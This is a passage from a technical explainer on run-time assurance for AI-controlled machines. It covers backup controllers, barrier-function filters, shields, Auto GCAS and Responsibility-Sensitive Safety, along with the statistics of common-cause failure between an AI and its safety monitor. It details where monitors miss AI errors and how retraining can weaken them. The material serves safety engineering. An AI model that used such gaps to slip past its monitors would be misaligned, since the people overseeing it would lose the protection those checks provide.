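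The second machine was a wheeled rover, much more like the warehouse robot. It had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two bends, using a network also trained in simulation. Its monitor used laser-scanner distances to define three zones. The backup capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

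Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones by driving the rover at a wall at top speed, about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, but the zones slowed it down and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

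That last result, one successful run at 2 metres per second, doesn't establish that the side zones are large enough for that speed. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and side zones large enough for high speeds would have repeatedly stopped the rover for no reason. Nesti and colleagues made the zones smaller on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the attack removed that limit.

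### Backups that nobody has verified

Everything so far depends on having a backup that engineers have verified in advance. That is easy when braking is enough, but hard for a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the product is running. The monitor always keeps one complete plan that it has already found to be safe. In each cycle,

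1. the AI proposes its next command;
2. the backup proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere the product can stay safely, such as at a standstill;
3. the monitor simulates the plan, and if it is safe, stores it in place of the old one;
4. the product carries out the first command of whichever plan the monitor now holds.

For example, the robot's network might output a command to drive forward for another tenth of a second, and the backup would add the braking that should follow. If the simulation shows the robot stopping short of the shelf, the robot drives forward. Otherwise, it brakes, which was the next step of the plan from the previous cycle. The same happens if the backup produces nonsense or the simulation takes too long. The AI gets control back as soon as the monitor accepts a plan that begins with one of the AI's commands.

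Mehmood and colleagues prove that the product stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. Such a monitor could reject every plan and leave a robot permanently parked, so they also prove a theorem about usefulness. The AI stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds that plan, and the monitor always accepts it.

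Simulations tested the design on groups of robots and of F-16 fighter jets. In one test, 15 jets started around a circle and had to cross it. When neural networks alone controlled the jets, two collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They moved in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the jets' motion, and the monitor needs enough computing power to check each plan in time.

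Other studies keep the verified backup and try to reduce unneeded switching. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) simulated a neural network controlling a microgrid, a small local electricity network. They derived the switching rule automatically from the proof that the backup is safe. The backup kept the microgrid safe even when an attacker was misleading the neural network. A later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, also works when engineers know only approximately how the equipment behaves. When the neural network was heading for a violation, the monitor switched on average only a few control periods before the violation would have happened. Switching late is the intended behaviour, but an average doesn't show how close the closest case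 was.

Having more than one backup also reduces switching, since each can recover from some states that the others cannot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applied this to a vehicle that had to stay within a metre of its intended path. The vehicle did so with an average of one intervention per run, and the backups never held control for longer than 1.05 seconds. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates in advance when a robot operating at the limits of its performance should switch. The method needs an accurate model of the recovery, but not of the risky manoeuvre before it.

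### A backup pilot for fighter jets

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, has used this design in regular service since 2014. The untrusted controller is a human pilot, who may faint in a hard turn, become disoriented, or focus on a target and lose track of the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

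Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts whether the jet is about to hit the ground, using the jet's position, a stored digital map of the terrain, and how quickly the jet can roll and climb. When waiting any longer would be too late, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The recoverable set is every state from which this manoeuvre would clear the terrain. Nobody has to describe that set in advance, because the computer can predict the manoeuvre from the jet's current state.

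*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how a student pilot over Arizona fainted in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third shout, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the student contributed to the recovery.

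Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier date. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, which corresponds to a *q* of 0.02.

Use of the automatic ground collision avoidance system is spreading. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week. Israel will fit it to its F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December. Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to hurry after one of Taiwan's F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, and they are now testing new flight software, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

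Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, so a cautious system would keep interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The system therefore waits until the last instant and then pulls up hard. An earlier, gentler recovery would be easier on the pilot, but the system would also take over in many dives that the pilot was about to pull out of. Waiting, however, leaves little room for errors in the map or the measured position.

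The record of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, is good evidence that a simple, well-tested backup can save lives, but it transfers only partly to AI. Auto GCAS can look up terrain on a stored map, whereas a warehouse robot's monitor has to detect people as they move around. A given jet also very rarely needs the system, since more than 600 F-16s were carrying it by about 2019 and it has made only a dozen saves. A poor AI controller might need its backup every day. The developers did test frequent use, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If all of them succeeded, the rule of three would support a claim, with 95% confidence, of fewer than one failure in about 530 demands under the conditions of those tests. A failure rate near that limit would be excellent protection against a mistake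 that a pilot makes once in a career, but if an AI made the same mistake daily, the backup could be expected to fail within a couple of years.

Pilots can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery. This makes sense when the system is wrong about the terrain and an alert pilot can see the error. Letting an AI pilot cancel would be dangerous, because the same sensor misreading that made it fly towards a mountain could lead it to cancel the recovery. A designer who replaces the pilot with an AI must therefore remove the ability to cancel.

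## Correcting each AI command before it takes effect

A filter checks every command from the AI and changes it only as much as safety requires, so the AI remains in control. For example, the warehouse robot's network might steer correctly around a shelf but command 2 metres per second where only 1.5 is safe. A filter would keep the steering and reduce the speed to 1.5, whereas switching to a backup controller would discard the whole command and brake the robot to a standstill.

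Filters usually act more gently than switches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that repeated switching can wear out actuators, the parts that move or brake a machine. It also notes that passengers would dislike a car whose only intervention was to brake as hard as possible. However, filters need more mathematics and more computing power.

### Safety cages and momentum

ISO/IEC describes a simple filter called a safety cage. Conventional software uses the current input to calculate an acceptable range of outputs, and restricts the AI's output to that range. A cage for the robot might block all forward commands when the scanner detects an obstacle less than half a metre away.

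That rule fails because the robot can't stop instantly. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs a metre to stop. If the cage blocks forward commands only within half a metre of an obstacle, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the cage blocked every command it was supposed to. The designers could move the limit out to 1.5 metres, but then the robot could never reach a packing station, however slowly it approached.

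ISO/IEC therefore considers limits of this kind unsuitable for most systems with dynamics (systems whose state takes time to respond to a command). The limit must account for how fast the robot is approaching the danger as well as how near it is.

### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function is a function h(x) of the product's state *x*, such as its position and speed. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

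dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and *k* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to danger it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the product starts in a safe state and every command satisfies the condition, *h* never becomes negative.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter chooses the permitted command *u* that minimizes |u − u_AI|², where u_AI is the AI's original command. For many machines, this is a standard problem that a small computer can solve quickly. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a filter on a real motor drive took at most 28 microseconds per check, out of 150 available.

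Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from an obstacle *d* metres ahead, so that h = d − 0.5. Driving towards the obstacle at speed *v* reduces *d* by *v* metres every second, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes

v ≤ k(d − 0.5).

If *k* is 1 per second and the obstacle is 2 metres away, the highest permitted speed is 1.5 metres per second. An AI command of 2 metres per second becomes 1.5, and a command of 0.4 passes unchanged.

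| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted speed | AI command of 2 m/s becomes | AI command of 0.4 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter restricts only motion towards the obstacle. Suppose a robot that can move sideways approaches a long shelf diagonally, at 1.4 metres per second towards the shelf and 1.4 along it. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the speed towards the shelf to 1 metre per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

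The filter makes the robot approach obstacles more slowly. If the network keeps commanding 2 metres per second, the robot takes 2.7 seconds to get from 2 metres away to 0.6, instead of 0.7 seconds without the filter. A larger *k* would shorten this time but require harder braking, because the filter reduces the speed at a rate of k·v. At 2 metres per second with *k* at 1, the robot must slow by 2 metres per second every second, which is the limit of its brakes. With *k* at 4, the filter would allow full speed until the obstacle was 1 metre away and then require four times the braking the robot has, so the robot would stop only as it touched the obstacle.

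The simple version also assumes that the robot's speed follows the command at once. To allow for momentum, designers can subtract the stopping distance and let the filter control acceleration instead of speed:

h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b),

where *b* is the strongest braking available. This *h* is non-negative wherever the robot can still stop in time, which is the recoverable set of a backup controller that brakes. With *b* at 2, *k* at 1 and the obstacle 2 metres away, a robot moving at 1 metre per second may accelerate by up to 0.5 metres per second every second. At 2 metres per second it must already be braking at 1.5. When *h* reaches zero, it must brake fully, just as a switch would make it do.

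### Shields for discrete choices

When a valve can only be open or closed, a filter cannot adjust a command to make it slightly safer. For such choices, engineers can use a shield, which blocks every action that could lead to a violation later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An AI learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

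An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and sometimes no water flows out. If the valve opens when the tank holds 94 litres, the tank could fill before the valve is allowed to close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute such limits by treating the problem as a game. One player picks the valve setting, and the other picks any inflow and outflow the tank's model allows. A program finds all the states from which the first player can avoid ever losing, whatever the second player does. The shield permits exactly the actions certain to lead to one of these states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

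A shield can act before the AI, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing an unsafe choice. In the second case, the AI may rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Either way, the rules stay outside the AI. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that building the rules into training means retraining the AI whenever they change. If the warehouse closed an aisle to robots, its engineers could update a shield without changing the network.

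In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car also learned faster. The researchers say the main drawback is that a shield needs an approximate model of the surroundings. For example, if the real inlet let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank.

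### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No filter can rule out every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set a narrower goal, that an automated car should never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, came from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It gives mathematical form to common-sense rules such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly.

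For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½Aρ² + (v_r + ρA)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. *A* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the braking it can be relied on to achieve afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

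Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, *A* at 2, *b* at 4 and *B* at 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If the gap shrinks below this, the rear car has half a second to react and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. It can do this with any driving software, including a neural network.

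The proof assumes that the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than *B*. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, 40 metres is not enough. Designers could allow for this by treating *B* as infinite, which raises the safe distance to 65 metres. With cars 5 metres long, that would cut a lane's capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour to 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such caution because it prevents a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

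*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the following-distance rules with formal proofs, for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. Mobileye's *AV Safety* page still lists the model among the company's technologies. In May 2026, the German testing body TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's wider safety approach for cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over.

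### What the guarantee depends on

All these proofs have conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a safe starting state, a valid model of how the machine moves, corrections the machine can make, consistent timing, up-to-date measurements with known error limits, and a fallback in case the filter finds no permitted command. In practice, a designer has to show that the model is correct, that the measurements are accurate and that the actuators are strong enough.

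Earlier versions of the 2026 paper *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reported that a filter had prevented every violation on a standard simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the researchers audited and repeated the study, they found violations on about 14% of steps. The safety margin was supposed to cover the errors in the filter's model, but it covered between 0.3% and 95% of the error, depending on which AI was in control. A margin calibrated with one version of an AI may therefore be too small for the next. This weakens one of the main attractions of run-time assurance, that engineers can retrain the AI without repeating the safety verification.

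Measurement errors can also make a filter fail. In *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), standard barrier filters with no allowance for noisy measurements had a safety rate of only 64%. Smoothing the measurements reduces noise but adds delay, and with one kind of smoothing the delay led to violations in 8% of runs. If the warehouse robot's scanner can be off by up to 0.1 metres, replacing 0.5 with 0.6 in the formula for *h* allows for the error.

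Moving people are harder to allow for. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the gap shrinks at that rate even when the robot stands still. The permitted speed falls to k(d − 0.5) − 1.5, which is zero at 2 metres. A filter that treats the person as a fixed obstacle would still permit 1.5 metres per second at that distance. If the person comes closer, the condition requires the robot to reverse.

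Actuator strength can change during operation. If a wet road cuts the following car's braking in the earlier example from 4 to 2 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises from 40 metres to about 96. A filter that still uses the dry-road figure would keep permitting commands from which the car could not recover.

### Collisions and lost performance in recent experiments

The most useful recent tests compared the same robots with and without a filter. In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026) used AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to turn written instructions into short moves, like going forward 25 centimetres. A conventional planner turned each move into a path, and the filter rejected any path on which the robot would lose more than 5% of its remaining clearance in a twentieth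 of a second. This limit is almost the same as setting *k* to 1 per second. If no path passed, the robot used a safe fallback, such as standing still.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a smaller test of 18 runs with another real robot.

| Real robot and task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
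| Kulkarni: humanoid, simple tasks | 33% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Kulkarni: humanoid, complex tasks | 50% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Kulkarni: four-legged, simple tasks | 67% | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| Kulkarni: four-legged, complex tasks | 91% | 8% | 46% | 54% |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models* | 27.8% | 0% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

The filters greatly reduced collisions without lowering the overall success rates. But the samples are small. The humanoid completed 75 filtered runs without a collision, so by the rule of three its true collision rate could be as high as 4%. The four-legged robot kept hitting thin wires, table edges and narrow poles because its older laser scanner had missed them, and a filter cannot keep a robot away from an obstacle that is missing from its map.

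Kulkarni and colleagues also report that the humanoid collided in all 60 of its longer runs without protection and in none of 60 with it. The unprotected runs also had no motion planner or route planner, so this comparison measures the combined benefit of the filter and both planners. A fairer test left the planner on in both conditions and put a fixed obstacle in the robot's way. The filter cut collisions from 80% of 20 runs to none.

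That test also showed a loss of performance that doesn't appear in the averages. When Claude chose the moves, the robot reached its target in four of five runs without the filter and in none with it. When Gemini chose them, the robot succeeded in two of five runs without the filter and in four of five with it. Five runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a filter can keep a robot safe yet stop it from reaching its target.

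Filters have also made robot arms safer. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to a learned controller. On a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the controller completed more tasks. They also ran it on a real arm while people interfered with the arm's work. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter looked ahead using an exact simulator of the robot's surroundings, which a real robot does not have. It made every learned controller safer, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, though in one set of 500 paired runs it made seven safe runs unsafe while making 122 unsafe runs safe.

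### When the filter does most of the work

ISO/IEC warns that simple limits on an AI's output can restrict it so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. Suppose the robot's cage allowed the network to differ from the old navigation software by only 0.1 metres per second. The robot would be about as safe as before but would drive almost exactly as before, so the warehouse would gain very little from the neural network.

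Barrier functions partly answer this objection because their limits tighten only near danger. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* reports that the filter changed the AI's command in only 7.8% of steps, so the AI's commands took effect unchanged in the other 92.2%. Designers can also tune the filter through *k*. A small *k* makes it act early and gently, while a large *k* makes it act late and abruptly, which requires strong enough brakes.

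A filter leaves little of the AI's contribution in place when the AI is bad or the safe region is small. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) studied an automatic assistant that shares control with a pilot. In the worst fault, the assistant's commands were 35 times too strong. The error in following the intended path was 77% larger than with the pilot alone when there was no filter, and 13% smaller with the filter. The filter protected the pilot well, but it was active between 67% and 100% of the time across the faults, and most of the assistant's commands never took effect. By recording how often the filter acts and how much it changes the commands, the makers could see whether the AI is still contributing anything.

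### When the AI relies on its filter

An AI that learns by trial and error while a filter corrects its commands may never learn to avoid danger by itself. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured this with three simulated robots crossing an arena with four obstacles. The robots were trained using a standard learning method and a barrier filter. When the filter was removed, they had collisions in 98.3% of test runs.

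During training, the filter turns many dangerous commands into the same safe one. The AI then receives the reward for the safe command even though it issued a dangerous one, so it learns to overvalue dangerous commands. It also gets no practice at near-collisions, because the filter prevents them. Hamilton and colleagues had already warned that an AI could become dependent on its filter in this way.

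One reply is to leave the filter on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects the AI's choices must stay active because the finished AI may still choose unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind an ideal filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter stays in use. An ideal filter blocks every unsafe action and restricts nothing else. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that an AI that the filter corrects during training can learn to avoid triggering unnecessary corrections, since they interfere with its task.

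However, real filters miss some dangers, and an AI that relies on its filter needs correcting more often, which gives the filter more chances to fail. The reply therefore works only if the makers also measure how often the trained AI needs correcting.

Gadipudi and colleagues instead train the AI so that it no longer needs the filter. Their AI learns only from the safe commands that the robots carried out, and it also imitates the filter's corrections in thousands of artificial near-collisions. Without a filter, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs. In 17 of 18 flights with real quadrotors, every aircraft reached its goal without touching anything. Removing the filter also saves computing time, because a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available for each command.

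For a safety-critical product, this training is more useful alongside the filter than in place of it. Even if all 1,800 runs counted as tests of a single system, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one run in 600 ends in a collision. When the same AI controlled 16 robots instead of three, 7% of runs ended in a collision. Without the filter, the makers would again have to show that the AI itself is reliable.

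## How independent the override is from the AI it checks

Filters and backup controllers reduce risk only if they work when the AI fails. Suppose low sun through a loading door blinds the warehouse robot's camera, and the navigation network fails to detect a person. A separate program that checks the network's commands using the same camera will probably miss the person too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two supposedly separate protections.

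### Separate parts that fail together

Two parts fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that the other has. Designers try to achieve this with separate hardware, separate development teams and different algorithms, but none of these guarantees it. Two computers running copies of one network make the same mistakes. Two teams that receive the same wrong requirement may both build it in, and two different algorithms can both miss a person who doesn't show up in the camera image they both use.

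Aviation engineers already distinguish independence from diversity. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists them as separate design principles. It also notes that the original version of ARP 4754, a guideline for developing civil aircraft, has one pattern for "dissimilar, independent designs" and another for designs that are only dissimilar.

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) traces the failure to the two computers that managed the pumping of fuel between tanks. Whichever computer seemed healthier took charge. Both had known faults that the rules allowed in flight. The one that took charge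 could not transmit on the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm when they got too low. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to reduce *f*, the number of unneeded interventions, since the fuel computers had better data. The condition made the alarm depend on the equipment it was supposed to check. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the device raise its alarm whether or not the fuel computers had failed.

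### Calculating the chance that both fail

Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ_A be the chance that the AI fails on a particular input, and θ_M the chance that the monitor fails on the same input. Averaged over all the inputs the product meets, these are p_A and p_M. If nothing links the two failures except the difficulty of the input, then

P(both fail) = p_A·p_M + Cov(θ_A, θ_M).

The covariance is positive when the inputs that are hard for the AI also tend to be hard for the monitor.

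Suppose the AI fails on one input in 1,000 and the monitor on one in 100. With no covariance, both fail on one input in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. Now suppose that one input in 100 shows a dimly lit aisle. The AI fails on 10% of the dim inputs and none of the others, which still averages one in 1,000. The monitor fails on half of the dim inputs and about 0.5% of the others, which still averages one in 100. The chance that both fail is then

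0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴,

fifty times worse than before. The covariance accounts for 98% of it.

| Share of the AI's failures that the monitor misses | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | the same |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times worse |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 times worse |
| 100% | 10⁻³ | 100 times worse |

The share in the left-hand column is *q* in the formula for the AI contribution, as long as the AI failures are dangerous. Makers who test the monitor by itself learn only p_M, which is 1% in every row.

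The covariance can also be negative if the monitor works best where the AI performs worst. Fenn and colleagues point out that an AI component may perform inadequately in parts of its operating domain, and that the monitor then needs to mark the component's outputs there as invalid. In this example, a monitor that rejected everything the network did in dim aisles would catch all of the network's failures, but would also keep the robot out of those aisles. Fenn and colleagues warn that each additional check makes the monitor more complex and therefore harder to verify.

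In practice, failures tend to coincide. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments in which separately developed programs with the same purpose could not be assumed to fail independently. A second program still helped considerably on average, but the benefit in a particular product can't be inferred from that average. They also mention that Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time, apparently with no critical failure where that diversity was present.

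Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise makers of automated vehicles not to assume independence and to base their estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. To do this, the makers can run the AI and the monitor on the same recordings and look only at the inputs on which the AI failed. By the rule of three, if the monitor catches all of 300 such failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1%. An AI that fails on one input in 1,000 would produce 300 failures in about 300,000 inputs. However, somebody has to establish the right answer for each input, and failures from one warehouse may not resemble those in the next.

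### Monitors simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for some monitors. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

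A perfect channel, in this sense, never fails in a way that matters to safety, however long it runs. (Littlewood and Rushby leave out broken hardware, which engineers can account for separately.) Let p_B be the probability that the monitor is not perfect. If it is perfect, the AI and the monitor can't both fail. If it isn't, assume the worst, that it fails every time the AI does. Both can then fail only if the AI fails and the monitor is imperfect, so

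P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

There is no covariance here because perfection doesn't vary from one input to the next. The monitor either contains a fault or it doesn't, and knowing which doesn't help us predict whether the AI will fail on the next input. If the AI fails on one input in 1,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that the monitor contains any fault, the bound is 10⁻⁵. This is the same figure as before, but it no longer depends on assuming independence.

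The result strongly favours simple monitors, because engineers can rule out faults only in something small enough to analyse completely. The evidence Littlewood and Rushby have in mind includes a formal specification that correctly captures the safety property, a proof that the software meets it, and final tests with no failures. A single failure in those tests disproves the claim that the channel has no faults, and the makers must replace the whole channel. With good evidence, Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

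A rule that cuts the robot's drive power when the scanner reports anything within 1.5 metres could meet this standard. A neural network that recognises people would almost certainly fail it, because enough testing will find a person the network misses. Its p_B is then 1, so the bound is no lower than the AI's own failure rate. *Q* may still be low for such a monitor, but the makers have to measure it.

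Aviation developers already apply more rigour to the simpler monitor than to the complex function it checks. According to Fenn and colleagues, the monitor is typically developed to level A, the highest of five levels of development rigour, while the complex function needs only level C.

### Doubts that apply to both channels

The bound assumes that somebody knows p_A and p_B. In practice, assessors have to judge them, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the AI fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the safety requirement, the same misunderstanding may have got into the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance *C* for causes common to both:

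P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B (approximately).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the limit recommended for claims about common-cause failure in British civil nuclear systems. With the figures above, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the makers then reduce both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, the product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound only halves, to about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all that work is wasted unless the makers can also justify a smaller *C*.

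Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the chance of both failing is below 10⁻⁸. The two doubts don't have to be independent, but 15% is a lot of doubt for a safety-critical product. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, has since extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, so an assessor no longer has to argue for strict perfection.

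The monitor must also avoid intervening unnecessarily, which can require stronger evidence. Failing to intervene does harm only when the AI has made an error, whereas an unnecessary intervention can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby judge a p_B of 10⁻³ sufficient for missed errors. For unnecessary interventions with severe consequences, they would want either a p_B of about 10⁻⁶ or tests showing that the monitor rarely raises a false alarm even if it contains a fault.

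A monitor's perfection covers only the property it checks, which may be a poor guide to the danger. The monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903 was working as designed, because its specification classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The robot's scanner may likewise miss a thin hanging tube even if the logic of its circuit is perfect. Detection varies from one object to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. The sensors therefore reintroduce the covariance, which is likely to be worst when the AI and the monitor share them.

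### How retraining the AI affects the monitor

Even with separate sensors, a monitor's usefulness depends on which mistakes the AI makes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car around a town, while a monitor with no machine learning tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked for them. The researchers ran five versions of the network, saved at successive stages of training, on the same 2,400 trips. They recorded each trip without the monitor, and if it ended in a crash, they replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds.

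The second and fifth versions were the two safest drivers without the monitor. The arrows below run from the second version to the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
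| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, further training made the network a safer driver but the car as a whole slightly more dangerous. An engineer who assumed the monitor would perform as well with the fifth version of the network as it had with the second would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual average was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to a finished product, because their car crashed every few kilometres. They also don't know whether the effect is common, but they say a safety argument can't rely on it not happening.

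In a simplified example, suppose the warehouse robot's network makes 100 dangerous errors a year, 90 of them towards solid objects that the scanner always detects and 10 towards hanging tubes that it never detects. There are 10 collisions a year, and *q* is 0.1. Retraining then eliminates 80 of the errors involving solid objects. This raises *q* to 0.5, because the scanner now misses 10 errors out of 20, but there are still 10 collisions a year. The warehouse becomes more dangerous only if the network starts making more of the errors that the scanner can't catch, perhaps by taking a shortcut through an aisle full of tubes. The makers therefore need to know which kinds of errors a new version makes as well as how many.

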